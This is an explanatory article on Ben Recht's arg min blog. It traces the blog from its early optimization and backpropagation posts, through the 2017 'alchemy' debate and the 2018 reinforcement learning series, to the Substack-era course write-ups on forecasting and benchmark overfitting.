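# Ben Recht's arg min blog: its history, themes and readers

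## What arg min is and how it began

arg min is a blog by Ben Recht, a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley. Its early posts were technical notes on machine learning and on optimization, the mathematics of finding the choice that makes a stated cost as small as possible. Over the years Recht has added write-ups of the courses he teaches, criticism of the way scientists use statistics and benchmarks, and arguments with people who forecast human-level AI or a catastrophe brought on by it.

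The blog is named after a piece of mathematical notation. The minimum of a function is its smallest value, and the arg min is the input that gives that value. For (x − 3)², the minimum is 0 and the arg min is 3. The blog's entry in a newsletter directory, Reletter's *arg min*, includes Recht's own pun on the name, "a blog of minimum value". It describes his subject as the history, foundations and validity of "optimally" (his quotation marks) automated decision making.

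By 2016 Recht had a reputation in the field. The bibliography *Random Feature Methods in Machine Learning* lists three papers that he and Ali Rahimi published in 2007 and 2008 on random features, a shortcut for fitting models to large datasets. *The zen of gradient descent* (2013), a blog post, recommended his 2013 lecture at Berkeley's Simons Institute and described it as a romp through about a semester of convex optimization.

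Recht first ran the blog on GitHub, and the old posts are still online. In *Digging in the crates*, Recht (2025) complained that Google refuses to reindex them and called the blog "a public repository of first drafts". The blog was running by 18 May 2016, the date of a post on computing derivatives in neural networks. Recht was the main writer, and Rahimi joined him as co-author in December 2017. Between January and June 2018, Recht published fourteen numbered parts of *An Outsider's Tour of Reinforcement Learning*. He moved to Substack in 2023, and in *Two years of substacking*, Recht (2025) hoped that subscribers would close the posts they found "too hypertechnical".

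### Gradient descent and the saddle

The technical posts assume readers know gradient descent, the method that most of machine learning relies on. It finds an arg min by computing the slope and stepping downhill. In the earlier example, (x − 3)², suppose the method starts at x = 0 with a step size of 0.1. The slope there is −6, so it moves x by 0.1 times 6 in the downhill direction, to 0.6. At 0.6 the slope is −4.8, so the next step moves x to 1.08. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3. In a neural network, x stands for all the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, and the function is the average error on the training examples. Stochastic gradient descent reduces computation by estimating the slope from one or a few examples at a time.

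A function of many variables can be flat at a point that isn't a minimum. At a saddle point, for example, it curves up in some directions and down in others, like a mountain pass. Some researchers in the mid-2010s blamed saddle points for the difficulty of training deep networks. The abstract of Recht's June talk, *What's so hard about optimizing deep networks?* (2016), attributed the difficulty to a "proliferation of saddle points". He responded with an example simple enough to solve by hand, which he had already written up in March as *Saddles again* (2016) for another blog, Off the Convex Path.

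In two variables the example is ½(x² − y²), which has a single flat point, a saddle at (0, 0). Gradient descent with step size 0.1 multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 1.1 at every step. If it starts at x = 1 and y = 0.001, almost exactly on the line that leads to the saddle, then after a hundred steps x has shrunk to about 0.00003, while y has grown to nearly 14 and keeps growing. Gradient descent reaches the saddle only if y starts at exactly zero, which has probability zero when the starting point is picked at random.

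To show that this behavior is not limited to quadratics, Recht added an example from a textbook by Yurii Nesterov, ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², which has a saddle at (0, 0) and minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Again, gradient descent converges to the saddle if it starts with y = 0 and to a minimum otherwise. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016), which Recht wrote with Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, proves the general result. It uses a theorem from the study of dynamical systems to show that the set of starting points from which gradient descent converges to a strict saddle (one with at least one direction of downward curvature) has measure zero, so a random start misses it with probability 1.

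The theorem does not bound how long the escape takes, and gradient descent can spend an exponentially long time near saddles, even from natural random starts. The people who worried about saddles were therefore partly right, since saddles can slow the algorithm greatly even if they don't trap it. Recht ended the post by asking what does make such problems hard, if saddles are so easy to avoid.

### Backpropagation by way of control theory

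Gradient descent needs derivatives, which are awkward to compute in a deep network. In his 18 May post *Mates of Costate*, Recht (2016) joked that he could write stochastic gradient descent in ten lines of Python and would sell it to the highest bidder. The derivatives come from backpropagation, an algorithm that applies the chain rule of calculus from the network's output back to its input and reuses intermediate results. Recht found the usual derivations confusing and preferred an older approach from control theory, the method of adjoints, which the optimization researcher Steve Wright had shown him.

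A deep network is a chain of functions, each feeding the next. Recht's opening move is to treat the output of every layer as an unknown in its own right, z₁, z₂ and so on, and to add a constraint for each layer: zᵢ must equal what layer i computes from zᵢ₋₁ and its own parameters. This looks like a step backward, since an unconstrained problem has become a constrained one. But optimizers have a standard tool for constraints, the Lagrangian. It attaches a multiplier pᵢ to each constraint, a kind of price for violating it, and folds everything into one expression:

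loss(z_last, y) − Σ pᵢ · (zᵢ − layerᵢ(zᵢ₋₁, θᵢ))

Here y is the correct answer and θᵢ the parameters of layer i. Setting the derivative with respect to each multiplier pᵢ to zero returns the constraints, so one runs the network forward and records each zᵢ. Setting the derivative with respect to each zᵢ to zero gives the backward pass, which computes the last multiplier from the loss and each earlier multiplier from the one after it. The slope for each layer's parameters is the layer's local derivative times its multiplier.

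A simple two-layer network shows how the procedure works. The input is 1, the first layer multiplies by θ₁ = 2, and the second multiplies by θ₂ = 3. The right answer is 5, and the loss is half the squared error. The forward pass gives z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 6, so the error is 1. The backward pass gives p₂ = 1 and p₁ = 3 × 1 = 3. The slope for θ₂ is z₁ times p₂, or 2, and the slope for θ₁ is the input times p₁, or 3. Differentiating ½(θ₁θ₂ − 5)² by hand gives the same slopes.

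Recht then applied the recipe to the simplest problem in control. A system has a state x, which changes at each step by the rule "next x = Ax + Bu", where u is the input that the controller chooses. The aim is to keep a quadratic cost low. The multipliers, which control theorists call costates, also follow a linear rule, but with time running backward and A replaced by its transpose. If A is the single number 0.9, an input's effect shrinks to about half a percent of its size after 50 steps, whereas if A is 1.1, the effect grows more than a hundredfold. People who train deep networks know this as vanishing and exploding gradients. In the linear case it comes from raising A to a power, though it can seem mysterious in a model with millions of parameters.

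In the post, Recht also traced the method to a 1961 paper by Arthur Bryson, citing the control theorist Stuart Dreyfus, but he could not find the proceedings containing it in Berkeley's engineering library. The post was a first draft in Recht's sense of the term, since he asked readers to trust that the procedure gives the true derivative and promised the proof for the next post.

Other early posts were more practical. Irpan (2017), writing about how to choose the settings that are not learned during training, referred readers to two of them. He took from them that random search, which tries settings at random, is simple and hard to beat.

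### The alchemy speech

In December 2017 NIPS, the main annual machine learning conference, gave Rahimi and Recht its test-of-time award for their 2007 paper, "Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines". The conference's *Opening remarks* list no other test-of-time award that year.

The paper dealt with a bottleneck. A kernel method makes predictions by measuring how similar a new example is to each example it has seen, using a similarity function, the kernel. This lets very simple mathematics draw complicated boundaries. But training normally requires the similarity of every pair of examples, and 100,000 examples make ten billion pairs. Rahimi and Recht replaced the pairs with random waves. Draw D random frequencies w and shifts b, and describe each example x by the D numbers cos(w·x + b). For a wide class of kernels, with the frequencies drawn from the right distribution,

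similarity of x and x′ ≈ (2/D) · Σ cos(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) · cos(wⱼ·x′ + bⱼ)

and the approximation improves as D grows. With a thousand waves the ten billion similarities become a hundred million numbers, and what remains is to fit a linear model, one of the best understood tasks in statistics. The waves themselves stay random, and nobody tunes them.

Rahimi, then at Google, gave the acceptance speech, and arg min published the text on 5 December as "Reflections on Random Kitchen Sinks". The line that spread, as Synced (2017) reported, was "Machine learning has become alchemy." Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) described the charge as being that the field was accumulating tricks that work well in practice but that hardly anyone understands. Its author, who teaches cryptography, often compares cryptography before Claude Shannon, and before Diffie and Hellman,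 to alchemy.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Facebook, answered within days. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the word alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineers built the telescope before anyone had a theory of optics, and the steam engine before thermodynamics. Theory comes later, he said, because theorists drift toward simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it starts to matter in practice. He also thought the speech was dangerous. By his account, the field had dropped neural networks for more than ten years because they came without guarantees that training would converge, despite ample evidence that they worked. He compared sticking with methods one can prove things about to hunting for lost car keys under the street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.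 He also took a dig at the prize-winning paper by listing "1957-style random feature methods" among the things researchers had busied themselves with in the meantime.

*Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a commentary from the same week, said that LeCun's points were good but argued against claims Rahimi had not made. Rahimi seemed to agree in *Response to Yann LeCun*. He wrote that mathematics for its own sake would not help and that the problem was teaching. In his view, newcomers meet whole models that seem to work by magic because experts do not pass on their knowledge in small pieces. He wanted people who are good at the alchemical style to supply those pieces as simple experiments and simple theorems.

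Rahimi and Recht (2017) published the longer answer, *An Addendum to Alchemy*, on arg min on 11 December. They wrote that by rigor they meant above all better experiments. Empirical work in the field had come to mean "beating benchmarks", and they wanted it to mean controlled trials that isolate a cause, as it does in physics. They asked researchers to work harder at justification without inventing less. They also said such trials could clear up a specific confusion. Practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent can train it, so a faster optimizer may fit the training data sooner and then do worse on new data. An outsider might conclude that gradient descent is unusually good for learning, when people have been selecting networks that suit it.

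The same post corrected the speech. Rahimi had shown three cases of unstable training, including a network that broke after a change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague traced that failure to a setting in Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. The new rounding had changed the setting from 0.999 to 1, which makes the algorithm divide by zero. The failure was an ordinary software bug, which made the example much less convincing. Another colleague objected that a demonstration on a two-layer network used an absurdly ill-conditioned problem. Its condition number, which roughly measures how unevenly the problem stretches different directions, was 10²⁰. Rahimi and Recht reran it at 10⁵, saw similar behaviour, and posted the code.

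LeCun and the two prizewinners disagree less than their quarrel suggests, because part of it was misunderstanding. Nobody was proposing to ban methods that lack proofs. They do disagree about the value of simple problems. LeCun thinks these are easier to study but that the answers lie elsewhere, while Recht consistently argued that they are worth studying. The next spring, Rahimi and several collaborators presented a paper documenting examples of the alchemy problem. Hutson covered it for the journal *Science* in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* In the story, as reposted by Awesome Capital (2018), Recht said that AI researchers should follow physicists in reducing a problem to a smaller "toy problem".

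Recht's early posts defend the habit fairly well. The two-variable saddle did not explain why deep networks are hard to train, but it cast doubt on a popular explanation and suggested a theorem. In January 2018 he applied the habit to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act by trial and error from a numerical reward. In *Make It Happen*, he wrote that audacious claims in press releases made him suspicious. His working rule for the series was that an algorithm that does crazy things on linear models will also do crazy things on complicated ones. Nobody has proved this rule, and even a method that passes every linear test can fail on the problem people care about, so LeCun's worry about the street light remains reasonable there.

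## The 2018 series on reinforcement learning

Recht opened *An Outsider's Tour of Reinforcement Learning* on 29 January 2018 with a list of claims about what reinforcement learning (RL) could do, from superhuman Go to cheaper cooling for data centers. He wanted to separate what was promising from what was "probably just hype", and to get more researchers to work on RL. Most machine learning summarizes data or uses it to make predictions, whereas an RL system acts, and its actions change the data it receives next. Recht considered RL the most valuable kind of machine learning and the one whose failures do the most damage.

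### A problem with a known answer

In *Total Control*, Recht (2018) restated RL in control engineering terms. An engineer who knows the rule that takes a system from one state to the next can write down a reward and use a solver. RL deals with the case where the rule is unknown. A model-based method runs experiments, fits a model of the system and designs a controller from it. A model-free method adjusts the controller using only its reward. Recht distrusted the model-free approach from the start because it requires engineers to disregard "400 years of enlightenment physics".

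To compare the two, he wanted a problem simple enough that the best answer is known. He justified this with the rule about linear models from the start of the series, which he named in *The Linearization Principle* (2018). He offered it as a minimum test for a method, and said that passing it proves little. His best example was Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. He and his colleagues had found that networks trained with Adam did worse on new data than those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. They used linear models to work out why, and built cases where gradient descent predicts perfectly and Adam does no better than guessing.

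For RL, Recht chose the control problem he had used in his backpropagation post, which engineers call the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. *The Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) gives the details:

next x = Ax + Bu + noise

cost = sum over time of (xᵀQx + uᵀRu)

Here x and u are lists of numbers, and the matrices A and B describe the physics. Q sets the penalty for being away from the target, and R sets the penalty for effort. In Recht's running example, a small drone has to reach a given height. Its state is its height and velocity, its input is the force of the propellers, and a larger R saves battery but makes the drone slower to reach the target.

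If A and B are known, the best controller over a long run is a fixed matrix times the state, u = −Kx, and a few lines of Python can solve the equation for K. When all four matrices are the number 1, K is about 0.62, so the controller removes 62 percent of the deviation at every step. In the RL version, the algorithm doesn't get A and B, but the experimenter has them and can measure exactly how far a learned controller falls short of the best one.

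Recht then set out the rules of the contest in *A Game of Chance to You to Him Is One of Real Skill* (2018). The algorithm proposes a policy, a rule for choosing inputs, and gets back a record of what happened. Every step of data counts against it. Control engineers have long worked on a similar problem, called iterative learning control, but they start with a reasonable model of the machine. By Recht's account, they rarely need more than a few dozen tries to beat a human, while RL needed millions.

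### Policy gradient and its noise

Recht's least favorite RL method was policy gradient, and he took it apart in *The Policy of Truth* (2018). It needs a randomized policy π with adjustable parameters θ, which gives each possible action a probability. Running the policy produces a trajectory τ, the record of states and actions, with a total reward R(τ). The slope of the average reward J is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(uₜ | τₜ; θ) ]

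where E means the average over trajectories and τₜ is the record up to step t. The derivation rests on one trick. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, which turns the slope of an average into another average, and one can estimate an average by sampling. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's choices and the system's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the system's responses drop out because they don't depend on θ. So one can run the policy, look at the reward, and make the chosen actions more likely in proportion to it, all without knowing any physics.

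The policy gradient formula never uses the derivative of the reward. Recht pointed out that without the dynamics, policy gradient maximizes a function by evaluating it at random points, which optimization researchers call derivative-free optimization. Such methods are slow and get slower as the number of dimensions grows.

A one-dimensional example shows how noisy the estimate is. Suppose the cost is u², where u has a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The true slope of the average cost with respect to the mean is 2. For a normal distribution, the slope of the log probability is (u − mean)/variance, so a single draw gives the estimate u² · (u − 1)/0.01. If u is 1.1, the estimate is 12.1, and if u is 0.9, it is −8.1. Over many draws the estimates average to the true slope of 2, but their standard deviation is about 10.7, so it takes about 11,400 draws to get the standard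 error down to 0.1.

The estimate is noisy because a cost of about 1 multiplies every draw, although only departures from 1 carry any information. The standard fix is to subtract a baseline, here the cost of 1 at the mean. The same two draws then give 2.1 and 1.9. The mean stays at 2, the standard deviation falls to about 2.9, and about 800 draws are enough. Adding 100 to every cost doesn't change the best u, but it raises the standard deviation of the estimate without a baseline to about 1,010. Recht made the same point by subtracting a million from every reward.

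He preferred random search, which measures the cost at two points on opposite sides of the current setting and moves according to the difference, so any constant added to the cost cancels. It needs two evaluations, and in this example its standard deviation is about 2.8, which makes it close to policy gradient with a baseline. This fits Recht's description of policy gradient as random search "in a clever outfit". It gives less support to his harsher verdict, that policy gradient and its derivatives are "legitimately bad algorithms", because practitioners normally use a baseline.

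### One flight against thousands

Recht did subtract a baseline when he ran his own comparison, in *A Model, You Know What I Mean?* (2018). He tested the methods on the toy drone, in flights of ten steps. The model-based method fed random inputs to the drone for one flight, fitted A and B by least squares, and solved the LQR problem as if the estimates were exact, which engineers call nominal control. The estimates were right to three digits and the controller was nearly optimal. The model-free methods had to find only two numbers. Policy gradient needed about 4,000 flights before its median run matched the result nominal control got from one flight, and its worst run was still unstable after 5,000.

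In *Updates on Policy Gradients* (2018), Recht responded to readers. Pavel Christof had told him that policy gradient works much better with Adam than with plain gradient descent. Recht tried it and agreed. Policy gradient now came close to random search, though it was still far behind nominal control. This is slightly awkward for the linearization principle, since he had used linear models to argue against Adam a few weeks earlier. He also fixed a bug in his own random search code. Other readers told him he was attacking a strawman, because nobody runs policy gradient without extra machinery. He replied that every added part is another thing to tune, and that with enough tuning one can overfit a single easy problem.

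So Recht moved to a harder problem, a made-up data center with three server racks that heat up and warm their neighbors. Without cooling, temperatures in this model grow by up to 2.4 percent a step, or about elevenfold in a hundred steps. Policy gradient did worse when he changed only the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Random search also often failed to keep the racks stable, and he said he probably wouldn't use it in his own data center. Nominal control failed too when it had only one run of data. The diagonal entries of A are 1.01, so an estimate just over 1 percent too low makes an overheating rack look as if it will cool by itself.

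These tests show that a model helps a great deal when its form is right. But they favor the model-based side, because least squares assumed from the start that the system was linear, which was most of what there was to learn. In *The Gap Between Model-based And Model-free Methods On The Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Tu and Recht (2018) proved a version of this advantage, also for linear systems. They showed that a standard model-free estimator can need more data than a model-based one to evaluate a fixed policy, by at least a factor of the number of state variables.

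### Random search on the walking robots

RL researchers cared more about simulated robots than about linear drones, so two of Recht's students, Horia Mania and Aurelia Guy, tried random search on the standard set of six tasks in MuJoCo, a fast physics simulator. The goal in each task, such as Hopper or Humanoid, is to move forward quickly. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) used a policy that was a single matrix, with no neural network. The matrix turns the robot's state into its action. In each round, the algorithm tries random changes to the matrix, along with the opposite of each change, and moves toward those that produced higher rewards. They added three refinements: dividing the step by the standard deviation of the rewards, rescaling the state variables to comparable sizes, and ignoring the least promising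 changes.

The table gives the number of simulated episodes each method took to reach a set reward, averaged over three random seeds. Natural gradient and TRPO are refined forms of policy gradient. The natural gradient column shows the better of two versions.

| Task | Target reward | Random search | Natural gradient | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 325 | 427 | 1,450 | not reached |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 1,973 | 8,640 | 10,000 |
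| HalfCheetah | 3,430 | 1,707 | 6,000 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 4,390 | 24,000 | 25,680 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 3,580 | 20,800 | 30,000 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | 6,000 | 142,600 | about 130,000 | unknown |

On Humanoid, the best linear policy scored 11,600, the highest score the three had seen. The method also used little computation, typically reaching 6,000 in 21 minutes on a machine with 48 processors, or 16 processor-hours. OpenAI's Evolution Strategies, a more elaborate random search that trains neural networks, took 10 minutes on 1,440 processors, or 240 processor-hours.

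In the blog post *Clues for Which I Search and Choose*, Recht (2018) wrote that random search with minor tweaks "outperforms all other methods on these MuJoCo tasks". The paper's own numbers don't support that. Soft Actor-Critic, a newer deep RL method, scored about 11,500 on HalfCheetah after ten million steps, against 5,024 for random search. On Walker2d, PPO, a successor to TRPO, reached about 3,500 after a million steps, and random search reached 894.

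The more lasting part of the paper is about how to measure performance. Random search needed so little computation that it could be run on a hundred random seeds, while most papers used fewer than ten. It succeeded about 70 percent of the time on five of the tasks and 20 percent of the time on Walker2d. Some of the Humanoids hopped on one leg or walked backward. Some published targets also meant little, because the simulator gives Humanoid 5 points for every step it stays upright. Standing still for a thousand steps earns nearly 5,000 points, and one team had used a target of 2,500. Recht concluded that the benchmark was easy and that conferences should stop using it to decide which papers to accept.

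The paper appeared at NIPS that December under a milder title, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, and NIPS published the referees' reports. Two referees were enthusiastic. The third remained unconvinced because the refinements had been chosen with these tasks in mind. This referee argued that custom methods usually do well on the problem they were made for, and that the appeal of the complex methods is that they are general. The objection is fair, and Mania and colleagues partly conceded it. They pointed out that their last refinement improved the scores of an already strong method, and took this as evidence that tuning can inflate anyone's results.

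The most useful reply came from Carnegie Mellon University, where Bagnell (2018) and his co-authors asked when random search should beat policy gradient. Random search perturbs the policy's parameters, while policy gradient perturbs the actions. They found that perturbing actions works better once the task requires more parameters than the number of action dimensions times the number of steps. *Exploration in Action Space* (2020), a later version of the paper, gives an example in which perturbing the actions means searching 6,000 dimensions, compared with 17 for the parameters. Recht's result should be expected on a problem like that, but it should reverse with a large enough policy.

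### Rough models and safe controllers

The later parts of the tour were more constructive. In *Lost Horizons*, Recht (2018) recommended model predictive control, in which the controller simulates a short way ahead, carries out the first step of its plan, observes the result and plans again. Constant replanning makes up for many errors in the model. The MuJoCo walking tasks were designed to test a controller of this kind. The controller can also learn to estimate the costs beyond the end of its plan, and a better estimate allows a shorter plan. Recht's Berkeley colleagues did this with a radio-controlled car, which drove better than a human operator after a few laps.

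Recht returned to the overheating racks in *Coarse-ID Control* (2018). The method fits a rough model, estimates how wrong the model could be, and designs a controller that works for every system within that margin. The controller therefore cools a rack that might be heating up, even if the best guess is that it's stable. *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) had worked out the theory, and Recht reported that the amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the number of state variables plus inputs. In his simulations, nominal control often produced unstable controllers and the robust method did not. He said that nominal control seems to work quite well in industry, and that nobody had a good account of when it is safe.

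That June he turned the series into a survey, *A Tour Of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), with LQR as the case study. The series also has a bonus post on scoring algorithms across Atari games.

### Policy gradient after 2018

In 2018 Mania and colleagues wrote that nobody had successfully used model-free RL on physical systems outside research demos. That is no longer true. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of deep RL's real-world successes in robotics.

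The larger change came from language models. In the basic loop Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a model writes answers to prompts, a second model scores them, and the RL algorithm adjusts the first model based on the scores. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answers instead. Lambert attributes a massive step in performance from late 2024 onward to large amounts of this training and to letting models think for longer. The algorithms are policy gradient methods. *Lecture 4*, part of the book's course material, lists REINFORCE first, which Recht had called "a terrible algorithm" in 2018, now with a baseline subtracted from the reward. Another method on the list, RLOO, samples several answers to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the other answers as the baseline for each one. If one of four answers is right, it gets a weight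 of 1 and each wrong answer gets −1/3.

Several of Recht's objections have little force for language models. He asked why anyone would randomize a policy when a deterministic one is at least as good, but a language model already produces probabilities. He objected to discarding knowledge of physics, but when a model writes text, the next state is just the old text plus one more word. Bagnell's rule also supports using policy gradient because the policy has billions of parameters, although he and his co-authors derived the rule for much smaller problems. Recht's points about noise and baselines have held up better, and engineers have built the remedy into the standard methods.

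Recht came back to the subject with the mathematician Damek Davis. Davis had noted in *Getting the hang of policy gradients by reframing optimization as RL* that Recht's 2018 post took a similar approach, treating policy gradient as plain optimization. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) asked what the popular algorithms maximize when an answer is either right or wrong. They showed that several of the algorithms are stochastic gradient ascent on an increasing function of p, the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. The function is log p for rejection sampling, which trains only on the correct answers. It is the arcsine of √p for GRPO, which Wolfe, in *GRPO++*, calls the most common choice for reasoning models.

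The arcsine arises because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, much as Mania and colleagues did with their robots. For right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and dividing the slope of p by it gives the slope of the arcsine function, up to a factor of 2. The algorithms therefore all push p upward but differ in how much weight they give each prompt. Maximizing p itself gives equal weight to a prompt the model gets right 1 percent of the time and one it gets right half the time, while GRPO gives the harder prompt about 5 times the weight and rejection sampling gives it 50 times. GRPO also gives extra weight to prompts the model almost always gets right, which is harder to justify.

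In 2018 Recht claimed that wherever policy gradient succeeds, a dramatically simpler algorithm will do as well or better. Rejection sampling is a plausible candidate for such an algorithm, and the 2025 result puts it in the same family as GRPO. But knowing what two algorithms maximize doesn't show which one trains the better model. Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, wrote that RL with checkable answers had been a significant success but that a principled understanding of why it works was lacking.

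## The move to Substack and the courses written up lecture by lecture

Recht launched the Substack version of arg min on 1 July 2023, judging by the post he wrote for its second anniversary. He doesn't explain the move there, but he lists his rules for writing. He blogs for the first hour of each working day and publishes once he reaches about 1,000 words. He aims for two posts a week and allows himself no more than four. Another rule, borrowed from Stephen Hawking, is that every equation halves the readership.

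By June 2026, Reletter had counted 395 issues, all free. That is about 2.6 a week, which fits Recht's target better than the directory's label of "daily". Readers can comment on the posts or write to him, and he says he reads everything they send.

Teaching supplies much of the material. In what he calls a live blog, Recht writes alongside a course, usually one post per class, so people outside Berkeley can follow. Recht keeps a separate page for each course. Three of the series show the range:

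| Series | Year | Subject | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate machine learning | 2023 | Prediction from data | How can a computer learn to predict from examples? |
| Paul Meehl's "Philosophical Psychology" | 2024 | Philosophy of science | How does science progress, and where does its practice go wrong? |
| "Forecasting: A Critical Retrospective" | Autumn 2026 | Forecasts and their uses | Why do people use numbers to feel certain about the future? |

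The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the lectures at the University of Minnesota in 1989, and Recht found the videos so addictive that he listened to them like a podcast. In the introduction quoted in *Paul Meehl's Philosophical Psychology*, Recht called his blog series on them an experiment in blogging about someone else's class. The series ran for three months, according to Jeremy Kun, who blogs about mathematics and programming. A reader's 2024 summary, *TLDR of Argmin's Summary of Half of the Meehl Lectures*, already counted 13 posts on five of the twelve lectures.

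### One argument across a semester

The forecasting seminar shows how a live blog can build an argument. In *Fall Semester Announcements*, Recht (2026) asked why Congress demands cost forecasts for proposed laws when everyone knows unforeseen shocks will make them moot. He wanted to compare fields where people forecast for different reasons, from meteorology to predictions of the end of the world.

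He introduced the main idea in the third class, on 3 September. American mutual funds have to warn customers that past performance doesn't indicate future results. Recht (2026) wrote in *Every Day You See One More Card* that nobody believes the warning, because people have little besides track records to judge a forecaster by. He then set out to show that the way one scores a track record leads to a particular forecasting method.

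Suppose, for example, that it rained on 30 of the last 100 days, and a forecaster has to pick one probability of rain for all of them. Each outcome is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't. If the score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, the best choice is 0.3, the past frequency, which scores 0.21. If the score is the average absolute difference, the best choice is 0, which scores 0.30, while 0.3 scores 0.42. The best forecast therefore depends on the scoring rule, and finding it takes no knowledge of weather in either case.

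In October the class read a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman, which Recht (2026) discussed in *Predictive Models Are Never Clean*. Breiman described two cultures. One assumes that a particular random process generated the data, and the other treats the process as unknown and looks for an algorithm that predicts well. He thought statisticians had committed almost entirely to the first, even though most of his consulting work required predicting things such as next-day ozone levels or a submarine's class from its sonar returns.

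The next class dealt with a forecast that nobody could score this way. In March 2020, epidemiologists at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 would kill 510,000 people in the UK if the government did nothing, 250,000 under milder measures and 20,000 under an aggressive shutdown. The 510,000 figure is impossible to check because the government did act. In *Into the Waves*, Recht (2026) considered the report closer to advocacy than to science. He objected that its numbers had no error bars and came from a simulation with over 900 parameters, almost all unknown.

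By November he was asking whether someone who predicts well must understand the world. In *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers*, Recht (2026) answered no, and said this can be proved mathematically. A forecaster could, for example, give a 100 percent chance of rain after every wet day and zero after every dry one. Over 1,000 days, the average forecast would match the share of wet days to within 0.1 percentage points whatever the weather did, because each forecast just repeats the previous day's outcome. Defensive forecasting, which Recht had surveyed with Juanky Perdomo in 2025, is a far more capable version of this trick. It chooses each forecast to correct for earlier errors, so that the record looks good on a chosen test no matter what happens.

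The rain example also shows the argument's limits. If each day independently has a 30 percent chance of rain, the copycat forecaster's average squared error is 0.42, twice that of someone who always says 0.3. So a good record on one easy test proves little, but a forecaster who keeps beating simple rules on a stricter score probably knows something.

On 4 December, in *Beyond the Forecast*, Recht (2026) named the connecting theme "metrical determinism", the idea that once someone has turned a question into data and a score, the rest is mechanical. His students had seen this in their own projects, which ranged from rain delays in cricket to air quality. They made all the important choices before the computing, when they decided what to count. He added in a footnote that this is the central theme of all his other classes too.

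The slogan is a little overstated. A score determines what the ideal forecast would be, but it doesn't supply the information needed to make one. Two weather services judged by the same score can perform very differently if only one has satellites. Recht seems to know this, since he had asked in August what hidden technology makes weather forecasts accurate.

His preferred alternative is to describe what might happen and plan a response. In *Qualitative Forecasts*, Recht (2026) drew on the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that firefighters and other experts match a situation to past experience and quickly imagine how it could unfold. Recht once spent six months trying to build machine learning systems that did the same, and failed. The topic came up only near the end of the semester, on a list of things the class should have covered, so the alternative got much less scrutiny than the methods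 it was meant to replace.

### How much use a test set can take

Recht has more faith in metrics when they are used to compare machine learning methods. In *Metascience of Pull Requests*, Recht (2025) listed three claims he had made repeatedly since moving to Substack: that classical inferential statistics offers no interesting insight into machine learning, that its lessons have misled people in the field, and that most progress has come from "frictionless reproducibility", a culture in which people share data and code so anyone can rerun a result and try to beat it. In September 2024 he even said that benchmarks are all the field has. His tone had changed since December 2017, when he and Rahimi complained that empirical work had come to mean beating benchmarks.

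The usual advice is to look at a test set once, because a model that someone has adjusted to score well on it may do worse on new data. The mathematics is more forgiving, at least to begin with. Suppose a model has some true error rate, and one measures its error on n randomly chosen test examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that the two differ by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With k models, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. Setting that to 5 percent and solving for ε gives

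ε = √( ln(2k/0.05) / (2n) )

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has 10,000 test images. The formula gives a margin of about 1.4 percentage points for one model and about 3.0 for a million. The margin grows slowly because k, the number of models, appears inside a logarithm.

The guarantee holds only if researchers choose all k models before seeing any test scores. In practice they look at the scores and then decide what to try next, which in the worst case ruins the guarantee. For example, a researcher could generate 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, reverse every set that scores below 50 percent, and take the majority vote on each question. The vote would get about 60 percent right on this test set and 50 percent on any new one, because the scores used to decide which sets to reverse carry information only about these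 10,000 answers.

In 2018 and 2019, Recht and three Berkeley colleagues, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar, tested whether years of competition had done something like this to the famous benchmarks. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. *Train Test Split* (2025), written by a reader of Recht's 2023 post on the work, explains that the team followed the process used for the original datasets and then scored years of published models on the new images.

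Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models' rankings largely held, and a gain of one point on the old test set usually came with a gain of more than one point on the new one. If overfitting had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, since their designers had the most old scores to learn from. Recht and his colleagues attributed the drop to the new images being slightly harder. The old test sets had therefore remained good for comparing models, though they overstated how accurate those models would be on new photographs.

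*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil, Recht and colleagues, looked for the same problem on Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction contests. Contestants can check their progress against one test set as often as the rules allow, while a second one, used only once, decides the winner. The paper found little evidence of substantial overfitting across more than a hundred contests.

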